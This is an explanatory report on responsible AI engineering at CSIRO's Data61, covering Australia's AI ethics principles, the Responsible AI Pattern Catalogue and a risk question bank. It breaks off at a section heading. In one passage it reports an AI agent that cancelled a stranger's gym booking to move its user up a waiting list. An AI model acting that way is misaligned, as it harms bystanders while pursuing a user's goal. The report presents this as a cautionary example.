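# Responsible AI engineering and foundation-model safety at CSIRO's Data61

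## What CSIRO Data61 is and how it came to treat responsible AI as engineering

Data61 was the data and digital research unit of the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency, from 2016 until CSIRO merged it into a larger unit in 2026. Its staff worked on machine learning, robotics, cybersecurity and software. One group studied what teams that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems should do in practice to achieve what the group calls responsible AI. Jon Whittle, who directed Data61 from 2020 to 2025, defined responsible AI in a 2023 essay for the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) as developing and using AI systems so that they benefit individuals, groups and society while keeping the risk of bad consequences as low as possible.

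CSIRO's main functions under the Science and Industry Research Act 1949 are to do research and help others use the results, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Funding and governance*, a chapter of an April 2026 Senate inquiry report. Its secondary functions include training researchers, publishing and technology transfer. Neither list includes regulation, and CSIRO cannot fine a company, license a model or order a product off the market. Its researchers' recommendations about AI have force only where a department, a standards body or a firm adopts them.

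The federal government gives CSIRO roughly A$1 billion a year. The Australian Government (2026) told the Senate that the 2026–27 budget committed a further A$387.4 million over four years, partly to steady the workforce. Outside partners pay for much of the rest. Doug Hilton, CSIRO's chief executive, told the inquiry that the agency would have half of its 4,200 staff on government money alone. A union delegate, Stephen Rintoul, complained that management once expected partners to cover 30 per cent of a project's cost and lately wanted at least 70. CSIRO replied that it sets no uniform ratio. A research group that relies on partner funding has good reason to produce things partners can use, and that probably had some influence on the guides, question lists and reference designs that Data61 produced.

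Three other bodies matter to this work. The National AI Centre, which began inside CSIRO and is now in the federal industry department, gives businesses practical guidance on adopting AI. The Australian AI Safety Institute, in the same department, tests advanced AI models and advises regulators. According to its *About us* page, its technical partners include CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Australian experts help write international standards through Standards Australia, the national standards body. None of the three polices AI companies. That falls to the agencies that enforce Australia's existing laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and discrimination.

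### The people, and what the staff cuts did

Five researchers recur in the responsible AI work, and all of them came to it from software engineering, which largely explains their approach.

Liming Zhu studies software architecture, the large-scale structure of software systems. He joined Data61 from its predecessor, National ICT Australia (NICTA), and headed the unit in its last months. He is now a research director at CSIRO. His CSIRO staff page, *Dr Liming Zhu*, also lists a seat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report and eight years as chair of Standards Australia's blockchain committee. Qinghua Lu leads CSIRO's Software Systems Research Group. She is the only Australian among the 40 members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and she leads its working group on security, systems and environmental implications, according to CSIRO's page *Dr Qinghua Lu*.

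Xiwei (Sherry) Xu, a principal research scientist, works on software architecture and AI agents. She has also applied the design-pattern method in another field, and CSIRO's *Dr Sherry Xu* lists a collection of patterns for blockchain applications among her publications. Didar Zowghi, a senior principal research scientist, leads a team on diversity and inclusion in AI. She specialises in requirements engineering, which establishes what a system must do, and for whom, before anyone builds it. She spent 22 years at the University of Technology Sydney before starting her diversity and inclusion research at Data61 in 2022, according to CSIRO's *Prof Didar Zowghi*. Whittle has left CSIRO and is now a professorial fellow in AI at Melbourne Business School, whose *Jon Whittle* page lists "A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering" (2021) among his publications.

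Whittle left on 14 November 2025. Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit* reported that the head of the manufacturing unit resigned at the same time and that Zhu became acting director of Data61. Within days CSIRO announced that it might cut 300 to 350 full-time research posts. A table in Parliament of Australia's *Challenges*, another chapter of the Senate report, divides the losses among four units: Environment, Health and Biosecurity, Agriculture and Food, and Mineral Resources. The four ranges add up to exactly 300 to 350, so none of these cuts were allocated to Data61.

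Data61 had already shrunk by then. Its staff union counts about 120 departures from July 2024, or roughly a fifth of the workforce. The CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with Manufacturing amalgamation* (2026) lists 118 of them: 59 people resigned, 42 reached the end of contracts that CSIRO did not renew, seven retired and ten casual workers lost their jobs. A CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm the figure of 120 to the press. Only 31 of the 118 held permanent posts. The most common job lost was the early-career research position, with 28 cases, so Data61 may later have fewer people to take over from its senior researchers. The union broke the losses down by site and job title, not by research topic, so the figures don't show how many of those who left worked on responsible AI.

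CSIRO (2026) announced in May that it was combining Data61 with Manufacturing as CSIRO Technology and would gradually phase out the Data61 brand. The staff pages of Xu and Zowghi still list them at Data61. Four of the five researchers remain at CSIRO, and Zhu and Zowghi both published articles there on AI risks in August 2026.

### From a discussion paper to eight principles

The work began with ethics, and with other people. In 2019 the federal industry department asked the public for comments on *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework*, a discussion paper that a Data61 team had written for it. None of the five researchers above was an author. The draft proposed eight principles, among them "do no harm" and compliance with the law. After the consultation the government revised the set, and in November 2019 it published Australia's AI Ethics Principles. They are voluntary,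 and there are again eight:

- **Human, societal and environmental wellbeing:** AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
- **Human-centred values:** they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- **Fairness:** they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- **Privacy protection and security:** they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
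- **Reliability and safety:** they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an AI system is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
- **Contestability:** people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
- **Accountability:** the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for the outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee the system.

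Part of the difficulty is that it is hard to disagree with any of these. Developers at a bank that wants to use a model to sort loan applications could read all eight and still not know which component to build first, what to test, or when they have done enough. Whittle made a similar point in his essay when he asked whether an organisation's definition of responsible AI was specific enough to be falsifiable.

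### What mathematics covered and what it left out

Machine learning researchers had been working on some of the same concerns with much more precision. Two of the eight principles suit mathematical treatment rather well.

One common definition of fairness asks that the bank's model approve applicants from two groups at the same rate:

P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

A developer can measure both sides on past applications and adjust the model until the gap closes. For privacy, the best-known definition is differential privacy. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a procedure M that computes something from them, such as a trained model. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

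P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether any one person's record was in the data. A mathematician can prove that a given procedure meets this condition.

Nobody has a comparable formula for contestability. An applicant whom the bank turns down needs to be told that a model was involved, and needs somewhere to complain and a staff member who has a record of the decision and the authority to reverse it. Training the model more carefully provides none of this. The same is true of accountability. The formula covers even fairness only in part, because it can hold for the model while loan officers overrule the model more often for one group than for the other.

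Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* that AI principles were too general for developers to use, while technical work focused on algorithms and covered only the few principles that can be analysed mathematically. They noted that ethical problems can enter at any stage of development and often involve many components of a system. Some development guidelines had tried to connect the principles to the technical work, but Lu and colleagues found that these were mostly high-level checklists for the development process, with too little about the finished product. The paper is based on a literature review and did not include observation of developers at work, so it is better evidence of what researchers had written than of where practitioners got stuck. Still, the loan example suggests that the diagnosis is right.

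Data61 had its own mathematical tradition. One of its groups built seL4, the core of an operating system, and used computer-checked mathematics to prove that the code meets its specification. In May 2021, iTnews reported in *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* that CSIRO was breaking up the group and moving its people to AI projects or letting them go. A proof like seL4's needs an exact specification, and no one has written one for most of the eight principles. The responsible AI researchers still used proofs where they could. In 2025, Zhu co-authored an award-winning paper on data that other people's models provably cannot learn from.

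### The system around the model

The team's answer started from the distinction software engineers routinely make between a model and a system. The model is the trained component, and the AI system is the model together with the software, data, people and procedures around it. In the bank's case, the system includes the application form, the database, the loan officer who sees the model's score, the letter to the applicant and the complaints desk. The applicant deals with this whole system, but fairness formulas mostly describe the model.

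The distinction matters more with foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots. A company that builds on a foundation model usually cannot change how its maker trained it, but can change nearly everything around it. For example, it can add guardrails, which check or restrict an AI system's inputs, outputs or behaviour while it runs. The need for guardrails grows when the company builds an AI agent, a system that uses a foundation model to plan steps towards a goal and acts through software tools such as a web browser or a payment service.

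Agents also raise the issue of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users and makers intend. In CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026), Zhu describes an Australian who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The agent cancelled a stranger's reservation when asked to move its user up a waiting list. This happened partly because the model chose that method and partly because the gym's booking software did not enforce the limits it displayed.

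In CSIRO's *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* (2026), Muneera Bano and Zowghi use the example of discrimination to argue that people are part of the system too. They asked GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot to produce 300 candidate profiles for four software engineering jobs and to recommend whom to hire. Both favoured men, especially for senior roles. Bano and Zowghi conclude that technical fixes are not enough, because people decide what safeguards a product has and how a company responds to complaints. This conclusion is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because it shows a skew in two models' output and does not compare a technical fix with an organisational one.

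### Collecting patterns

To help developers design the whole system, the team borrowed the idea of a pattern, which is a reusable solution to a problem that recurs in a given context, written up with its benefits and drawbacks. The architect Christopher Alexander developed the idea for buildings in the 1970s, and programmers adopted it in the 1990s. A pattern is more concrete than a principle, so a team can build from it, but it is less exact than a formula and is not a proof.

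Lu and colleagues searched five literature databases for papers that offered a concrete design or process for responsible AI, and excluded those that only discussed high-level frameworks. From the remaining papers they drew 14 design patterns and placed each at the stage of a system's life where it takes effect. Before deployment, a *bill of materials* provides a machine-readable record of the system's components and their suppliers. While the system runs, an *AI mode switcher* lets people turn off the AI component, override a decision or return to an earlier state. When something goes wrong, an auditor can consult the *ethical black box*, a log that cannot be altered afterwards, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

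For each pattern they also recorded which principles it serves, whom it affects, which other patterns go with it and what its drawbacks are. The black box supports accountability but can compromise privacy, since a log complete enough to settle a dispute will contain a good deal about the people involved. Knowing this drawback helps the bank's developers see that two of the eight principles conflict, and where in the design they will have to choose between them. Similarly, a second copy of a critical component makes a system safer but also slower and more expensive to run.

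The collection offers little evidence that the patterns work. The review could establish that researchers had proposed a solution, and for many patterns Lu and colleagues point to a commercial product that does something similar, such as driving simulators for autonomous cars. They did not measure whether a system with a given pattern caused less harm than one without it. They also left out most of model training because they wanted features that a team can build into a finished product.

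The 2022 patterns have a further limit. Whittle's essay divided an organisation's work into governance, process and product, and the patterns belong almost entirely to product. He placed AI's wider effects on society outside all three categories. These included the energy that data centres consume and the use of low-paid workers in Africa to label violent text to make ChatGPT safer. He called these risks the hardest to manage and, arguably, more important than the others. Adding components to a loan system will not address them. Governance and process were easier to include, and the team did so in a larger collection, the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue.

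## Choosing practices from the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue is an online collection of about 60 patterns for people who build, buy or oversee AI systems. CSIRO compares it to a deck of instructional cards. CSIRO researchers' earlier interviews with their colleagues help explain why the team wanted to go beyond the 14 design patterns of 2022.

### What practitioners told the researchers

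For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), three interviewers spoke to 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers who worked with AI, for a median of 37 minutes each, between February and April 2021. Every interviewee received a summary of Australia's eight AI ethics principles beforehand and picked the three or four that mattered most in their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, fairness in ten, contestability in eight and human-centred values in three. Because people were choosing a few principles out of eight, a low count doesn't prove that they thought a principle unimportant. Some described conflicts between principles. One interviewee said that differential privacy could make a model less useful, and another had avoided the problem by working only on data that raised no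 privacy concerns.

In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the same interviews to identify gaps in engineering practice. They concluded that teams tended to assess ethical risk once and then forget about it. Teams also wrote their ethical requirements as broad objectives that nobody could check. Many wanted to keep monitoring systems after release but had little guidance on how. One team checked its data by hand to make sure that no frame showed a person. An interviewee who worked on drones asked who is responsible when a remote pilot tries to switch the system off and it doesn't respond, for instance because the radio link has failed.

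Some of these conclusions rest on little evidence. To support the finding about one-off assessments, Lu and colleagues quote an interviewee who described a lengthy privacy assessment but did not say whether it was repeated. All 21 interviewees worked at CSIRO and had either volunteered or been suggested by a colleague. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees' views may not represent those of other AI developers. The interviews also took place before the catalogue existed, so they are evidence of what practitioners at CSIRO needed, but not of whether the catalogue met those needs.

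### How the team compiled it

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reviews academic papers and material that companies, governments and other practitioners publish outside journals. The team searched Google and the same five academic databases as for the design patterns, using terms for AI, for solutions and for each of the eight principles, and covering sources up to 31 July 2022. They then followed up references from a starting set of highly cited papers. They included scientific papers and industry articles that presented a governance, process or design solution for responsible AI, or a tool for building responsible systems. They excluded sources that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms, along with books, dissertations and anything not in English. One researcher screened the results and another checked a random sample. The final set contained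 205 academic items and 69 from practitioners.

The team then looked for solutions to write up as patterns. For example, a few papers described protecting privacy with federated learning, which trains a model across many devices so that the data can stay where it is. This became the *federated learner* pattern.

The practitioner half of the search was less thorough than the academic half. The team read only the first ten pages of Google results, which probably favoured large and well-known firms. It also counted each company once, so 13 tools from Microsoft became a single item. As with the design patterns, none of the selection rules required evidence that a solution worked, although Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023) wrote in a companion article, *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, that they had analysed "successful case studies".

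### Groups, levels and the template

The companion article reports 63 patterns but lists only 62. Twenty-four are governance patterns, which are structures and rules for overseeing AI, such as a risk committee. Another 17 are process patterns, which a team carries out during development, such as writing testable requirements. The remaining 22 are product patterns, which are features of the finished system, such as an off-switch.

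The governance patterns work at three levels:

| Level | Who applies the patterns | Whom they affect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Regulators, consumer groups and companies' own oversight staff | Companies that make or buy AI | Regulation, certification, trust marks |
| Organisation | Boards, executives and middle managers | Employees, users, consumers and people subject to AI decisions | Risk committee, staff training, bill of materials |
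| Team | Product managers, developers, testers and operators | Users, consumers and people subject to AI decisions | Diverse team, documentation templates, failure analysis |

Lu and colleagues use lending to illustrate two of the roles: a loan officer is an "AI user", and a loan applicant is an "impacted subject". The applicant has a stake in nearly every pattern, but she can apply governance patterns only through a consumer group acting for her. A bank cannot adopt an industry-level pattern such as regulation on its own, but it can sometimes take part in one, such as a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try out a new product on a small scale for a limited time, with relaxed rules and some safeguards. The Australian government runs one for financial services. The drawbacks are the cost of applying and the chance that a product that works in a small trial will fail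 in a large market.

Every pattern follows the same template: context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. Like the 2022 patterns, each entry also names the people affected and the principles served, and adds who should use the pattern and when. Another field records whether the pattern aims at trustworthiness, meaning how well a system meets the principles, or at trust, meaning how well people believe it does. A bank, for example, could gain people's trust even if its system didn't meet the principles. The drawbacks field is probably the most useful part of the template, since checklists usually leave drawbacks out. Zhu wrote in an article for the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, a business policy think tank, that putting responsible AI into practice was no "box-ticking exercise".

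### Patterns from each group

Suppose the bank with the loan applications buys its credit model from a supplier and builds the rest of the system itself. The first process pattern it would meet is *AI suitability assessment*, in which the team asks whether the system needs AI at all. Fixed rules may be cheaper to build and easier to predict, although the assessment also takes time and money.

If the bank goes ahead, the *verifiable ethical requirement* pattern calls for restating each principle as something that a person or a machine can check later. For fairness, the requirement might be that approval rates for two groups of applicants stay within two percentage points of each other. Lu and colleagues advise teams to revise or remove any requirement they cannot check. This removes empty promises, but it also makes the principles that are hardest to measure the most likely to disappear. They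 give human-centred values as an example of a hard-to-quantify principle, and the CSIRO interviewees raised it least. Lu and colleagues add that when requirements conflict, developers usually satisfy one and override the others.

The bank would then write tests for its requirements. In CSIRO's *RAI Acceptance Testing* (RAI means responsible AI), the tests work as a contract between the customer and the developers, and a named person can take charge of testing for each principle. The tests need frequent updating and cannot cover every concern.

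The bill of materials is a governance pattern that covers the parts a company gets from others. In CSIRO's *RAI Bill of Materials*, management keeps a list of the system's components that gives at least each one's name, version and supplier, the components it depends on, who wrote the entry and when. If someone discovers a flaw in a software library, the bank can look up which of its systems contain that library. Staff have to update the list whenever the system changes, and its accuracy depends on the tool they use to produce it.

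Lists like this are already used outside responsible AI. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026), industry groups have developed common formats for them, and governments have begun to require them to make software supply chains more secure and transparent. But an ordinary software list would show the bank only which version of a library it runs, not what data went into the credit model. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest adding two kinds of document that machine learning teams already use: a model card, which reports where a model came from and how it performs, and a datasheet, which gives similar information about a data set. Even with both, the list only makes it possible to trace a problem, and someone still has to look for one.

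Another governance pattern, the *role-level accountability contract*, sets out in advance who is accountable if the system misbehaves. It keeps developers thinking about ethics at every step, but it may put staff under stress. In a further pattern, CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, an organisation estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. CSIRO acknowledges that ratings can be subjective, that organisations often do the assessment only once, and that the work can take attention and money away from reducing the risks.

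Once the system is lending money, a product pattern called the continuous validator compares its outcomes with the requirements. The credit score is an output, while whether the two groups of applicants actually got loans at similar rates is an outcome. In CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator*, the bank sets how often the check runs and what result triggers an alert to rebuild the model. One known use is an Amazon service that watches for changes in a model's bias while customers are using it. Like the verifiable requirement, the pattern is a poor fit for risks that are hard to quantify. For example, applicants who never found out how to complain would not show up in the bank's figures.

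CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* leaves the choice of whether to use AI to the people running the system. The pattern combines several mechanisms:

- a kill switch that shuts the AI component down at once
- a human expert who approves or overrides decisions before they take effect
- a fallback that returns the system to its state before a decision
- a built-in guard that lets the AI component run only under preset conditions, such as loans below a certain size
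- a channel for questions and complaints.

CSIRO warns that switching back and forth can harm performance in systems that must respond in real time, and that the results depend heavily on the quality of everything other than the AI. The bank therefore needs loan officers who can still assess an application by hand. The fallback also has limits, because although the bank can withdraw an approval before it pays out, a wrongly rejected applicant may already have lost a house. CSIRO's list of drawbacks doesn't include the drone engineer's worry that the switch itself may not work.

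The patterns are more useful together, which is why the template has a field for related patterns. Suppose the validator finds that approvals for one group have fallen outside the agreed range, which it can do only because somebody wrote the requirement in a form that software can check. The alert goes to the person in charge of testing for fairness, who switches the AI from making decisions to making suggestions. Developers use the bill of materials to see whether a supplier has changed a component, and the ethical black box to see which applicants were affected. The accountability contract names the manager who has to answer for the problem. The product patterns give the bank figures on fairness, and the governance patterns make people responsible for acting on them.

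### A chatbot for financial services

The companion article, whose writers include one from the Australian bank Westpac and one from the software company Atlassian, works through a customer-service chatbot for a financial firm, built on IBM's Watson Assistant platform. Experts at the firm write the answers, and the AI mainly has to recognise which question a customer is asking. Made-up answers are therefore much less of a danger than with ChatGPT, which the article discusses at the start.

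Lu and colleagues divided the work into six stages and recommended a risk assessment at each. The table below shows the other patterns they chose. They did not assess the patterns' drawbacks in this case, so the last column lists drawbacks from the catalogue.

| Stage | Risks | Patterns chosen | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unethical purpose, offensive name or tone | User story, verifiable requirement | Stories scale badly, and some principles are hard to verify |
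| Conversation design | Sensitive or biased training data, experts with similar backgrounds | Data requirements, verifiable claim, diverse team, staff training, explainable interface | Communication gets harder in a mixed team, and training covers only some issues |
| Implementation | Wrong settings, weak points in data storage and links, biased sample questions | Customised agile process, joint development of AI and other software, mode switcher, data requirements, version registry, reuse of checked components | Tracking versions adds cost, and AI and software teams work differently |
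| Testing | Ethical problems in the test cases | Assessment of test cases, acceptance testing | Tests need frequent updating |
| Deployment | Problems that grow with scale | Phased release, standardised reporting, control of access through interfaces | Running several versions is complex and expensive |
| Monitoring | Missing or wrong metrics, unethical questions or answers, biased feedback | Black box, independent oversight, cross-validation, blind testing | Logs can compromise privacy, and overseers may lack independence |

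At the planning stage, the firm would collect user stories, which are short statements of what a particular person wants from the system. In the article's example, an Indigenous customer wants the chatbot to respond in English and in an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a testable requirement that every response come with a choice of languages, including an Indigenous one. According to CSIRO's *RAI User Story*, the writers' biases can influence the stories, and a team may miss some concerns.

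The diverse team at the next stage serves a practical purpose. Ideally, the chatbot would learn from real customer questions, such as those in call-centre logs, but these are hard to get, so experts make the questions up. If the experts all have similar backgrounds, they may not think of how other customers would phrase things.

Lu and colleagues apply the mode switcher to the platform's machine learning features, so that developers must approve any setting the software suggests before it goes live. They attach no pattern to the customer's wish to reach a human, which the article mentions earlier as something for the writers to consider when they design the conversation.

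At the monitoring stage they added two practices that the catalogue lacked, blind testing and k-fold cross-validation. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into k parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the rest. It is a standard statistical technique and an odd fit for a collection whose compilers had excluded papers that were only about algorithms.

The study uses 21 of the catalogue's patterns, counting the risk committee they also recommend. Only three are product patterns, probably because IBM supplies the platform and the firm has little of the product left to design. But the 21 don't include the bill of materials, which is meant for buyers in this position, or the continuous validator, though the chatbot has a monitoring stage. The template can help a team find candidates because it gives each pattern's users, context and stage, but Lu and colleagues provide no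 rule for ranking the candidates or deciding when a team has enough. This leaves a lot to judgement, and they report that many organisations lack people who can assess AI risks and rely on project teams to assess themselves.

The study shows that the people who wrote the patterns can match them to plausible risks. Lu and colleagues conclude that it demonstrates the catalogue's usefulness, but they do not report that a firm built the chatbot this way, that customers fared better, or that another team would have made the same choices.

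### What the team added after 2023

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) presented the approach in *Operationalizing Responsible AI at Scale*, a three-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. In February 2024 they published a book, *Responsible AI*, which reproduces the catalogue and adds a reference architecture, a general plan of how the product patterns fit together in one system. The book also has a chapter on techniques for fairness, privacy and explainability, which brings back some of the algorithmic work that the review had set aside. Its subtitle, *Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, is a rather stronger claim than the review supports, since "best" implies a comparison with other practices.

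The website version of CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* now has a group of patterns for interaction between people and AI and another for individual principles. It also maps the patterns to the European Union's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company that already has to meet one of these can use the mapping to find relevant patterns, but adopting a pattern does not amount to compliance. CSIRO has added investors to the list of stakeholders, and a separate catalogue covers AI agents.

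Some entries now deal with foundation models. After the release of ChatGPT, CSIRO added several of OpenAI's practices to the known uses of the continuous validator pattern, including monitoring after release and tests for dangerous behaviour such as self-replication. These tests fit the pattern only loosely, because it is about checking the outcomes of a system in use.

### Evidence that the patterns help

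The catalogue supports its patterns mainly with known uses, some of which are stronger evidence than others. Amazon's bias monitor is a fair example of continuous validation in a working AI system. Other known uses come from different fields. For independent oversight, Lu and colleagues cite the US board that investigates civil aviation accidents. The board's example gives some reason to think that outside investigators could help with AI if they had comparable access to records. The *incentive registry*, which would record rewards for an AI system's ethical behaviour, has much weaker support, because neither of its known uses rewards an AI system for behaving ethically. One is a registry that encourages researchers to practise open science, and the other is a tool that rewards honest participants in federated learning.

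The book's case studies are closer to practice. One chapter covers how the telecommunications company Telstra governs AI according to risk, and another covers an independent audit of Reejig's recruitment software. Such cases can show that a practice is workable in a real firm, but not how much harm it prevented unless there is a comparison.

Research on AI governance more broadly has the same gap. *Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) reviewed 61 papers and found that only 19 were empirical, while the rest discussed existing literature. Just five made clear who should govern, what they should govern, at which stage and by what means. The catalogue is clearer on these points because its template has fields for users, stage and solution. But Batool and colleagues, who also worked at Data61, wrote that significant questions remained about how effective governance solutions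 are in practice.

Guidance of this kind may also fail to reach the people it is for. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), researchers in Gothenburg, Sweden, interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four industry experts. They found a gap between published methods and practice, and a lack of operational frameworks to guide practitioners. They did not test Data61's catalogue, which had been online for more than two years by then. Their participants may not have known about such collections, or may have found them hard to use.

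The limitations Lu and colleagues list mostly concern their literature search, which may have missed relevant studies because researchers use "responsible AI" and several other terms loosely. They said in 2023 that they still planned to test the catalogue's utility, usability and effectiveness in industrial projects. CSIRO's list of related papers, which runs to 2025, includes no trial of the catalogue apart from the chatbot study. A useful trial would give the catalogue to some teams and not to others, then compare the risks they caught, the hours they spent and the complaints they received. The chatbot study also assumed that a team knows its risks before it picks a pattern. To help teams identify their risks, Lu and colleagues were building a bank of risk questions, with the catalogue as one source of recommended remedies.

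## Assessing the risks of an AI system with a question bank

The Responsible AI Question Bank contains 245 questions that help people find out what could go wrong with an AI system. The Data61 team started by studying the many similar lists that governments, companies and non-profit groups had already published.

### What earlier frameworks asked

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk. Nine came from government bodies, six from non-government organisations and one from Microsoft. Thirteen are questionnaires for developers about a system's purpose, data and likely effects. The other three give general advice.

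Xia and colleagues worried that the results depended too much on the opinions of whoever filled in the form. Many frameworks also listed questions without showing how one depended on another. Only the European Union's list changed its later questions according to earlier answers. Five of the 16 frameworks clearly explained what to do about an identified risk, and four offered no remedies.

Remedies can also create new risks. If the lender in the loan example has its officers review every refusal, the officers may bring their own prejudices or start approving the model's decisions without reading them. Only two frameworks included questions about such risks, and only briefly. Of the 11 frameworks that named the principles they served, all covered wellbeing and human-centred values, but only five covered contestability.

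This was a comparison of documents. Xia and colleagues did not test which framework caught the most problems in a real system.

### From 382 questions to 245

Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) report in *Responsible AI Question Bank* that the team took every risk question from five of the frameworks: those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the EU, Canada, the state of New South Wales and Microsoft. An earlier version, *QB4AIRA* (2023), explains that the team chose these five because they were well known, contained actual questions and came from different regions.

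The team started with 382 questions and merged the overlapping ones to get 293. After trying these out, they added ten questions from the EU's AI Act and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. The final total is 245, so they must have merged or dropped about 80 of the earlier questions. They sorted the rest under Australia's eight AI ethics principles:

| Principle | Questions | Example, in simpler words |
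|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 14 | Do you record the environmental impact of training the model? |
| Human-centred values | 17 | Could the system interfere with a user's own decisions? |
| Fairness | 32 | Do you check your data and models for bias and write down the results? |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Do you assess what kinds of data you hold? |
| Reliability and safety | 42 | How accurate does the system need to be for this use? |
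| Transparency and explainability | 32 | Did you design the system to be interpretable from the start? |
| Contestability | 4 | Is there a process for people who want to challenge a decision? |
| Accountability | 57 | Have you documented who is responsible for what? |

The question counts mostly reflect how much the source frameworks covered each principle, so they are a poor guide to importance. Contestability has four questions because only the Canadian and New South Wales frameworks had questions directly about it, while 22 of the accountability questions come from the ISO standard.

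Each question also has a level and a stage. Level 1 questions are broad and go to executives and senior managers. Level 2 questions go to the managers and staff who oversee a project, and level 3 questions go to the people who build the system. The stage is when to ask the question, for example during planning or design.

### Following one risk from the boardroom to the developers

The lender might refuse an applicant and be unable to tell her why. Lee and colleagues give three questions about this risk, one for each level.

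The level 1 question is whether all users can understand the outcome. The lender's chief risk officer would probably say yes, because the refusal letters are in plain English. At level 2, the project manager must say whether the team designed the system with interpretability in mind, meaning that a person can follow how the model reaches its result. The manager may have to admit that the lender bought the model for its accuracy and added the explanations to the letters later.

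At level 3, the developers say whether they looked for the simplest and most interpretable model, and they can support their answer with evidence. For example, they could build a scorecard that adds up points for ten facts about an applicant, then run it and the purchased model on the same 20,000 past loans to compare how well each predicts who repaid. If the scorecard is right 84 per cent of the time and the purchased model 85 per cent, the lender has given up clear explanations for one percentage point of accuracy.

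This result should change the answers to the higher-level questions. If the reasons in the letters don't match what drove the score, the chief risk officer's answer was wrong, even if the letters read well. Lee and colleagues suggest using the lower-level answers together as a "crude metric" for the higher-level question.

The wording of the top question still leaves a gap. In the pattern catalogue, the user is the loan officer, not the applicant, so the lender could truthfully answer yes because its own staff understand the scores.

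### Rating the risk

Once assessors have found a risk, they rate it. Lee and colleagues used a standard matrix with three steps for likelihood and three for consequence. A common way to fill in such a matrix is to score both from 1 to 3 and multiply:

| | Minor (1) | Moderate (2) | Severe (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlikely (1)** | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
| **Possible (2)** | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
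| **Likely (3)** | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

If the lender is already using the model, it can measure the likelihood. Staff could take 200 refusal letters and check whether the stated reason matches what drove the score. If half don't match, "likely" is a fair description. Before launch there are no letters to check, so the likelihood is a guess.

The consequence is harder to estimate at any stage. Someone refused a second credit card may lose little by not knowing why, while someone refused a mortgage may lose a house. If the assessors rate the harm as moderate, the risk scores 6 and counts as high, but if they rate the harm as minor, the risk scores 3 and counts as medium.

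They also have to decide whether to rate the likelihood of harm to one person or across everyone the system affects. If one refusal in a hundred gives a false reason, any particular applicant is unlikely to receive one, but a lender that refuses 20,000 people a year will give about 200. Because the matrix multiplies the two scores, a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance both score 3. The ratings are therefore more useful for deciding what to look at first than for comparing harms.

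The assessors enter the result in a risk register, which lists each risk with its causes, any existing mitigations and the person responsible for it.

### Trials on eight research projects

Lee and colleagues tried the questions on eight AI projects at an unnamed national research organisation in Australia. The projects were at an early stage and covered areas such as food, health and energy. For each one, the team chose three to five questions per principle and interviewed the project lead, usually with other senior members, for an hour and a half. They used level 1 and 2 questions in the first round, in January and February 2023. In a second round a few months later, they looked into the risks found in the first, mostly with level 3 questions.

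Accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because projects had not documented who was responsible for what and could not trace their work well. Transparency was also a significant risk, while contestability, wellbeing and human-centred values looked relatively safe. The low risk rating for contestability is probably of little use for judging a lender, since early research projects have made few decisions that anyone would want to challenge.

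The best evidence that the questions were useful came from a drug discovery project, whose leader had not considered the risks in agreements with universities about who owns chemical formulas stored in their repositories until answering them. Others complained that there were too many questions for a low-risk system and that some didn't suit the stage their project had reached. In response, the researchers linked each question to a stage.

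Lee and colleagues conclude that the question bank was effective at uncovering risks, and the drug discovery case shows that it can reveal something a competent person has missed. But the study had no comparison group, and an experienced assessor might have found as much in an hour and a half of ordinary conversation. Lee and colleagues also did not report whether the problems the projects later ran into were the ones the questions had identified. The project leads could answer questions at all three levels because they were researchers themselves, which Lee and colleagues accept may not be true in many commercial projects.

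### Bias from a chain of decisions

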